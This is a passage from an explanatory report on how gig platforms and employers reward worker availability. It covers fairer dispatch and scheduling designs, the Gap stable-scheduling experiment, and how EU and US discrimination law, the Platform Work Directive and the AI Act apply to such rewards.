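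Place can matter as much as time. Li, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers*, interviewed six ride-hailing drivers, including a woman with care duties who wanted to stay close enough to home to get back quickly. The app did not take this into account. (The same drivers suspected that it stopped sending them tasks when they were close to earning a bonus. They had no proof, but linear pay would at least remove the temptation.)

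Some people will game a system like this. A rider could declare only the most profitable hours, or declare a long shift to qualify for a guarantee and then refuse every order. Paying each slot according to how hard it is to fill partly solves the first problem, because popular hours then carry no supplement. To address the second, the company could withhold the guarantee from people who refuse nearly everything, but a stricter test comes closer to scoring acceptance rates again. The company can also ask for two weeks' notice of changes to declared hours, with exceptions for emergencies. Policing absences tightly can create other problems. When Boston's transport authority checked medical leave more strictly, unexcused absences rose.

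### A share of offers for newcomers

Even if the company scores people only on what they could have done, new workers and those returning after a long illness have nothing to score. The company can set aside a share of the offers for a random draw among everyone who is qualified and free. If it draws for five of the 25 good routes and gives the other 20 to the people with the longest hours, B can expect about three routes instead of none.

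Reserving a share of the busy sessions does not by itself break the kind of loop that trapped Sara. Suppose two of the six busy sessions are set aside and divided equally. Sara gets one and Marco gets five, so she earns €106 a week, up from €100, and he earns €130, down from €136. But she has worked only one busy session out of six, and if that continues to count against her, she will book second every week.

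Random offers leave less work for the people at the top of the ranking, and customers are worse off if the newcomers do worse work. But the company learns from these offers how much better its top-ranked workers really are.

The offers in the draw also have to be valuable. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) makes this point about rankings in general, using the example of a restaurant that may earn more from being shown to nearby users at peak times than from being shown just as often off-peak. Likewise, a newcomer who gets a tenth of all offers will not earn a tenth of the income if those offers all arrive at slow times, such as Tuesday mornings.

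### Fairness constraints in dispatch and rostering

A company can also write the gap it will tolerate into the allocation objective. For example, it could maximise on-time deliveries on the condition that B's hourly pay is at least 97 per cent of A's. In the two-group example, this would allow an elasticity of up to about 1.1. The company would need to know who belongs to which group, and the condition would not help any group it had overlooked.

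Research on dispatch more often limits the differences between individual workers, which requires no group data. Nair, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Gigs with Guarantees*, simulated three rules on real orders from an Indian food delivery company. One aimed for the fastest delivery. Another tried to give couriers equal work for each hour they were logged in. The third, their own proposal, guaranteed each courier a certain amount of work per logged-in hour and paid a top-up if the orders fell short. These are the results for the city with the most orders:

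| | Fastest delivery | Equal work | Guaranteed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delivery time (minutes) | 15.91 | 16.08 | 16.68 |
| Inequality of income per logged-in hour (Gini) | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average work per courier (hours) | 2.31 | 3.26 | 2.19 |
| Cost to the company (fastest delivery = 100) | 100 | 141 | 106 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income per hour and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. Both fairer rules removed most of the inequality. Equal work slowed deliveries by only 10 seconds, because the software could send a courier from further away while the restaurant was still cooking. Those longer trips also meant couriers had to do 41 per cent more work to deliver the same orders. Guaranteed work made customers wait 46 seconds longer than the fastest rule did and cost the company 6 per cent more.

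The amount of work a company guarantees couriers affects its costs. Suppose it must ensure €10 for every logged-in hour, and there are enough orders to keep couriers busy half the time. If it guarantees only a quarter of an hour's work per logged-in hour, it must pay €40 per hour worked to ensure €10. But couriers work half the time, so each logged-in hour costs €20. If it guarantees half an hour's work, it can pay €20 per hour worked, and a logged-in hour costs €10. Raising the guarantee further saves nothing, because the company has to make up for the missing work with top-up payments. Nair and colleagues prove that the cheapest guarantee equals the share of time for which there is work, provided the software spreads the work ideally.

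Since the guarantee is proportional to logged-in time, it would give A and B equal hourly pay and leave B with 75 per cent of A's total. An optional setting also turns away people for whom the company can't expect to meet the guarantee, a weakness that New York's couriers would recognise. A simulation of past orders can't show how many people would log in just to collect top-ups.

Newer simulations also suggest that a fairer division need not slow the service much. *RideSkill* (2026) tested a ride-hailing dispatcher with an adjustable fairness setting. Turning it up reduced the differences between vehicles without much effect on overall performance. The setting made less difference when the software was also moving idle vehicles to busy areas. Idle vehicles tend to be those with low income, so moving them had already evened out much of the difference.

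In *LLM-ODDR* (2025), a language model assigns orders to drivers. It receives each driver's income so far, completed orders and idle time, along with an instruction to treat fairness among drivers as a priority. Changing such an instruction is easier than redesigning an algorithm, but "fairness" could mean fairness in total income or in income per hour. A driver who came online an hour ago has a low total but may have a high hourly rate.

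For fixed shifts, the obvious fair rule is that every worker takes a turn at every shift. *The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (van Lieshout and van Rossum, 2025) proves that this requires at most one more worker than an ordinary roster. If a weekly timetable has a maximum of 20 shifts running at once, an ordinary roster needs 20 people and a full rotation needs 20 or 21.

Their proof builds the rotation by always moving to the unassigned shift that starts soonest. If getting through every shift this way took more than 21 weeks, some shift would still be unassigned after 20 weeks. In each of those weeks, the rotation would have been busy with a different shift when the unassigned one started. Those 20 shifts and the unassigned one would all overlap, which contradicts the assumption that at most 20 do.

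The theorem assumes that every worker can take every shift. Dana can't work evenings, so she would lose the job if everyone had to rotate through evening shifts. Kobayashi and colleagues' roster suits her better because it balances the burden among people who can share it and exempts part-timers from weekends.

### Steadier schedules at Gap

All the remedies so far change how the company distributes or pays for the work. Earlier notice changes the work itself. Unlike linear pay, it can narrow the gap in total earnings, as the small difference in planned overtime in Boston suggests. If earlier notice let B's 20-hour workers add a five-hour shift, B would earn 81 per cent of A's total under linear pay, up from 75.

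*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of steadier scheduling that the clothing chain Gap allowed in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Nineteen stores adopted the new practices and nine served as controls. The researchers assigned 25 of the 28 stores at random, and the other three had piloted the programme and continued with it. Managers in the 19 stores tried to standardise shift times and give people similar shifts every week. They promised a core group at least 20 hours, and staff could swap shifts through an app. Thirteen of the 19 stores also received extra staff at set times.

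Every store in the experiment, including the controls, was already publishing schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts. The results therefore measure only what steadier schedules add to early notice.

Williams and colleagues reported that median sales rose by 7 per cent and sales per hour of labour by 5 per cent. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), a later journal article, reported a 3.3 per cent rise in sales. Hours of labour fell by 1.8 per cent, so sales per hour still rose by 5.1 per cent. The first report estimated $2.9 million in extra revenue over 35 weeks, for about $31,200 spent on extra staff. With the later sales figure, the extra revenue would be roughly half that, and neither estimate deducts the cost of the goods or of managers' time.

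The company gained more clearly than the average worker did. In the second quarter of 2016, when the programme was at its peak, staff in the 19 stores worked 18.3 hours a week, compared with 19.9 in the control stores. At the same hourly wage, that is 8 per cent less pay. About half of the part-timers in both sets of stores wanted more hours. But for the 77 people in the core group, weekly hours rose from 21 to 26. Three-quarters of the staff were women, but the experiment was not designed to measure a pay gap between the sexes.

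Steadier schedules also place a burden on headquarters, which has to make its own decisions earlier. Changes in the number of customers explained only 30 per cent of the week-to-week variation in labour hours. Store managers blamed much of the rest on late changes to deliveries and promotions, and on visits from senior executives.

An employer can also create the low availability that a score would then penalize. At Gap, 49 per cent of part-timers had a second job, in some cases because Gap offered them so few hours. When a manager asked people to stay late, some had to leave for their other job.

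### Easier handover

Staff at Gap could hand over a shift more easily when they posted it earlier. Colleagues picked up 72 per cent of the shifts posted on the app at least a week ahead, half of those posted one to three days ahead, and 30 per cent of those posted less than 24 hours ahead, although the late postings may also have included more unpopular shifts. A company that plans earlier therefore depends less on the few people who are always available.

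When the work requires knowledge of a client or case, people also need shared records. In Goldin's model, better records reduce δ, the share of output that the employer loses when someone works short hours. The table uses the earlier law firm example, where a full-time lawyer produces 100.

| Share of full time | Output with δ = 0.5 | Output with δ = 0.1 | Best pay elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
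| 0.7 | 35 | 63 | 56 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 36 | 28 |

If the firm switched to linear pay and left δ at 0.5, it would pay 70 to a lawyer who works 70 per cent of full time and produces 35, and it would soon look for reasons not to employ part-timers. At δ = 0.1, the same lawyer would produce 63, so linear pay would cost the firm only 7 more than she produced. Even if the firm paid part-timers exactly what they produced, they would earn more there than anywhere else. Pharmacy changed in roughly this way.

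Good records take time to write. If every lawyer spends 5 per cent of the week on them, a full-timer's output falls from 100 to 95, and the output of a lawyer working 70 per cent of full-time hours rises from 35 to about 60. The firm breaks even with about one such part-timer for every five full-timers. The full-timers may still object, because thorough records make them easier for clients to replace and so weaken their position when they ask for more money. A firm that wants usable records will probably have to reward people for writing them.

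## How the law treats rewards for availability

An employer can generally pay extra for availability. If the reward disadvantages a group that the law protects, courts decide whether the employer has a good enough reason for it. Newer European laws on platforms and AI require companies to disclose how their software makes decisions and to check its effects.

### The steps of an indirect discrimination claim

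EU law on equal treatment of women and men at work raises four questions about a rule such as the one that gives Luis first pick:

- Is the rule neutral? The ranking applies to every courier and does not mention sex.
- Does it put one sex at a particular disadvantage? Dana's own loss is not enough. She would have to show that the rule tends to disadvantage women, for example because far fewer of them can offer 50 hours.
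- Does it serve a legitimate aim? The company wants riders in the evening, and a court is unlikely to object to that.
- Are the means appropriate and necessary? The ranking has to bring out evening riders, and there must be no less harmful way to do it.

Dana has to present facts that point to a disadvantage. The company then has to prove that its aim is legitimate and its means proportionate.

Other EU directives apply the same test to religion, disability, age, sexual orientation and ethnic origin. A Jewish rider could therefore challenge a score that counts Friday nights, but a rider with a second job could not, because no directive protects people on that ground. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the ban on indirect disability discrimination also protects parents who care for a disabled child, and that employers must adapt these parents' working conditions unless this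 would be a disproportionate burden. The case concerned an Italian station worker who had asked for fixed morning shifts so that she could look after her severely disabled son.

The Court used to be more lenient towards employers. *J P Jenkins v Kingsgate (Clothing Productions) Ltd* (1981) concerned a clothing factory that paid part-timers 10 per cent less per hour than full-timers, which is convex pay in its simplest form. All but one of its 35 male employees worked full time. The Court held that such a difference was unlawful only if it was really an indirect way of paying a mostly female group less, and it told national judges to consider the employer's intention. Five years later, in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*, the Court asked whether the employer's measures were appropriate and necessary to achieve its objectives, a test that a company can fail even if it never meant to underpay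 women.

### Danfoss and flexible hours

*Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia* (1989), the Court of Justice of the EU ruling usually called the Danfoss judgment, deals directly with pay for availability. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and length of service. Employees knew their total pay but not how much each criterion contributed. A union sued on behalf of two women and lost at first because it had figures for too few people. It then produced data on 157 workers showing that the men earned 6.85 per cent more on average.

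The Court ruled that when a pay system is completely opaque, a worker only has to show that women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its system does not discriminate, which in practice means explaining how it works.

The Court also distinguished between two meanings of "flexibility". The employers' side had said at the hearing that willingness to work different hours did not by itself earn a supplement, and that managers assessed the overall quality of people's work, including their enthusiasm and initiative. The judges answered that women's work cannot be worse in general, so if a supplement for quality consistently favours men, the employer must have misapplied it and cannot justify it.

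The Court accepted that women may do worse when flexibility means adapting to variable hours and places of work, because they more often have household and family duties. An employer may still reward this adaptability if it shows that it matters for the worker's specific tasks. Danfoss did not have to show this for its length-of-service supplement, because the Court assumed that experience generally makes people better at their jobs.

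### KfH and overtime thresholds

EU law also protects part-time employees regardless of sex. Under a framework agreement that became law in 1997, employers may not treat them less favourably than comparable full-timers solely because they work part time, unless there is an objective reason. This partly fills the gap in EU equality law that De Micheli and colleagues identified, but only for employees.

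Paying a higher rate above a fixed number of hours can breach this rule. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-660/20* (2023), a part-time pilot challenged an airline that paid more once pilots flew a set number of hours in a month, with the same threshold for part-timers and full-timers. The Court ruled that such schemes must not put part-timers at a disadvantage.

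In *KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU applied the same reasoning to ordinary overtime. KfH, a German dialysis provider, paid a 30 per cent supplement only for hours above the full-time norm of 38.5 a week, calculated over each month. Two part-time carers sued, one working 40 per cent of full-time hours and the other 80 per cent. The carer on 40 per cent was contracted for the equivalent of 15.4 hours a week and would have had to work 23.1 extra hours before earning any supplement, whereas a full-timer earned it from the first extra hour. The Court held that applying the same threshold to everyone treated part-timers less favourably.

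The Court rejected both justifications that the German court had asked about. The first was that the supplement discouraged employers from ordering overtime, but it encouraged them to order it from part-timers. At a wage of €20, an extra hour would cost KfH €26 from a full-timer but €20 from a part-timer, so rostering software that minimised wage costs would assign the overtime to part-timers. The second was that a lower threshold for part-timers would be unfair to full-timers. The Court replied that both groups would then earn the supplement from their first hour of overtime.

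Women made up 85 per cent of KfH's part-timers but also 68 per cent of its full-timers, so most of those who benefited from the rule were women too. The Court said that this did not defeat the claim, and that the better comparison is the share of each sex that the rule affects. From KfH's figures, about 58 per cent of the women worked part time, compared with 35 per cent of the men. Statistics are only one kind of evidence, because the legal definition depends on whether a rule is by its nature likely to disadvantage one sex.

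Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for one of the carers on 5 December 2024, according to Mondaq's *Overtime pay for part time workers*. She received a time credit for the missing supplements and €250 in compensation for sex discrimination.

### Applying these rulings to software

None of these rulings concerned software, so we can only infer how they would apply to it. A weekly bonus for reaching a fixed number of hours looks the most vulnerable to challenge, because it closely resembles the pilots' scheme. If full time is 40 hours, the €100 bonus for working 45 hours could be scaled for a 20-hour contract to €50 for working 22.5 hours. With basic pay of €15 an hour, a half-timer who just reached the lower threshold would then earn €17.22 an hour, the same as a full-timer who just reached 45 hours. But a parent who cannot work even 2.5 hours beyond the contract would still get no bonus.

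Many gig workers have no contracted hours to scale the threshold to. A court could instead use the hours they declare in advance, but these judgments do not require it to.

The ranking that gives Luis first pick would probably have to pass the test in Danfoss. The company could show that evening availability matters for evening deliveries, but not that it matters for the daytime orders it uses as the reward. It would also have to explain why the €4.50 evening supplement would not work. Its best answer might be that the supplement costs €90 a week, but the Court of Justice has held in another case that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely by the cost of avoiding it.

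A law firm would have a better defence if its clients needed one particular lawyer at short notice, because availability would then matter for that lawyer's tasks. Neither Danfoss nor KfH limits how steep the reward may be, but a premium far above the value of continuity would be hard to justify as necessary. A company could also present a score based on completed jobs as a reward for experience and rely on what the Court said about length of service. That argument has some force, since experienced Uber drivers earned more per hour, but it would be weaker for a score that counts only the past 30 days.

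Gig workers could find it difficult to prove the disadvantage because they rarely have access to one another's pay records. The Bologna court did not ask for such figures in the Deliveroo case, but another court might.

### Disparate impact in the United States

American law reaches similar results but divides the burden of proof differently. A worker must first show that a particular practice has a disparate impact on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the worker can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In the United States, therefore, Dana would have to propose the evening supplement herself, whereas in Europe the company would have to show that nothing less harmful than its ranking would work.

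The Supreme Court created the disparate impact doctrine in 1971 in the case about Duke Power's diploma rule, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that investigates job discrimination, then decided to close pending complaints that relied on this doctrine alone. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue, but they have to investigate and pay for the case themselves.

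Federal law would be a weak tool against availability rewards even with active enforcement. The Civil Rights Act's employment rules cover employees, but most gig companies classify their workers as independent contractors. The rules also let employers base pay on how much people produce, as long as they don't intend to discriminate, and a company might use this to defend ranking workers by completed jobs. Part-timers have no general right to equal treatment. Federal overtime law requires time and a half only above 40 hours a week, whatever a person's usual hours. The European court rejected this kind of uniform threshold in KfH.

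State law can go further. California's employment regulations specifically state that using software to screen or rank job applicants by their schedule may disadvantage people because of religion, disability or a medical condition. An employer whose software has that effect must show that it is job-related and necessary, and must let applicants ask for an accommodation.

Accommodation is a separate right, which the executive order did not address. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Gerald Groff, a postal worker who refused for religious reasons to deliver parcels on Sundays. It held that an employer may deny a religious accommodation only if granting it would substantially burden its business. Such a ruling can excuse one person from Sunday shifts, but a bonus for working on Sundays would remain for everyone else.

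### The Platform Work Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates the software used to manage platform workers. Its rules on algorithmic management protect both employees and self-employed people.

The directive requires platforms to tell workers which kinds of decisions their software makes or supports, the main parameters it uses and their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the outcome. Workers must receive this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Under these rules, Deliveroo would have had to tell its riders at least how much weight it gave each of the two statistics in its booking score.

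At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing or abandoning the system. The staff who do this work must have the authority to override the software. Only a human may suspend or close an account.

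Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision the software makes or supports. For serious decisions, such as refusing payment or restricting an account, the platform must give written reasons. Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

The directive also prohibits platforms from using these systems to infer a worker's health or disability, but not their sex. The ban stops a company from guessing who is ill from missed sessions, but a platform that wants to know whether its ranking disadvantages disabled riders will probably have to ask riders whether they are disabled.

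The directive does not cover ordinary employers, such as a clothing chain that schedules its shop staff by software, because a digital labour platform must organise work at a customer's request and provide its service at least partly at a distance, for example through an app. It also excludes companies whose main business is sharing assets. Even in platform work, people who count as "business users" under another EU regulation do not have the directive's rights to explanation and review. Wang explains that this regulation requires companies to disclose their main ranking parameters and handle complaints, but lets them withhold details that would help people game the system. Someone who assembles furniture for private households through an online marketplace, and contracts with them directly, may well be a business user.

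The directive could also help riders indirectly. It presumes that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and those facts can include the use of automated systems. An availability score could therefore help prove that a rider is an employee, and the rider could then use the protection for part-timers. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

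EU countries had until the same day to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, but until a country implements a directive, workers there generally cannot enforce it against a private company.

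The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and Wang notes that none had by early November.

### The AI Act and task allocation

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. A system that ranks workers by reply speed or attendance would probably count as high-risk, while one that fills a roster without considering anyone's past behaviour might not.

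Developers of high-risk systems must assess risks to fundamental rights, check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers must inform staff before using such a system. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will not replace the platform rules, which the Act should not affect, according to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

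The AI Act has two weaknesses in how it treats rewards for availability. First, its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it may not cover a simple sort by weekly hours, though it would cover a model that learned to favour the same workers. The Platform Work Directive avoids this problem because it applies to automated systems of any kind. Second, the AI Act places most duties on the developer, who may not know what objective the system is given. A restaurant that sets the objective by telling a general-purpose agent to fill a shift quickly might itself count as the developer of a high-risk system, but few restaurants would realise this.

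### Whether the law reaches the objective

A platform can disclose what it rewards without revealing how steeply pay rises with hours. Suppose one platform pays in proportion to weekly hours and another in proportion to their square. Both can truthfully say that hours are the only parameter and carry all the weight. Group B would earn the same per hour as group A on the first platform but 78 per cent as much on the second. Platforms also have to explain how behaviour influences decisions, so a strict regulator could insist on the formula, but a lenient one might accept a vague sentence.

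Explanations and reviews of individual decisions would not have helped Sara much, the rider who lost the busy sessions after her son fell ill. If she asked why Marco had booked first, the company could correctly answer that he had a higher score, and a reviewer would find no mistake in the calculation. Enforcement against platforms has also focused on individual decisions, especially decisions to remove people. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

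The evaluation required every two years could do more, because a platform that finds a high risk of discrimination may have to change the system. But the platform carries out the evaluation itself, and the directive does not specify which groups or hours to compare. If the platform compares only riders with equal scores, it will find nothing wrong with the score. It also does not have to act on a gap that affects only people without legal protection, such as those with a second job.

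Indirect discrimination law addresses the objective most directly, because a court has to ask whether the reward needs to take this form. The Court of Justice's reasoning in KfH points to the alternative, a threshold proportional to each person's hours. But lawsuits are slow. The German court referred KfH to the Court of Justice in October 2021 and gave its own ruling more than three years later. A platform could change its ranking many times in that period, and Deliveroo had already dropped its booking system by the time the Bologna court ruled.

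The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which countries were due to implement by June 2026, imposes duties on employers even if nobody sues. Employers with at least 100 workers must report pay gaps between women and men who do equal work. They must review their pay structure with workers' representatives if women's and men's average pay differs by 5 per cent or more in any category of workers and they neither justify the difference nor correct it within six months. If group A were men and group B women, an hours elasticity of about 1.2 would be enough to produce an hourly gap of that size.
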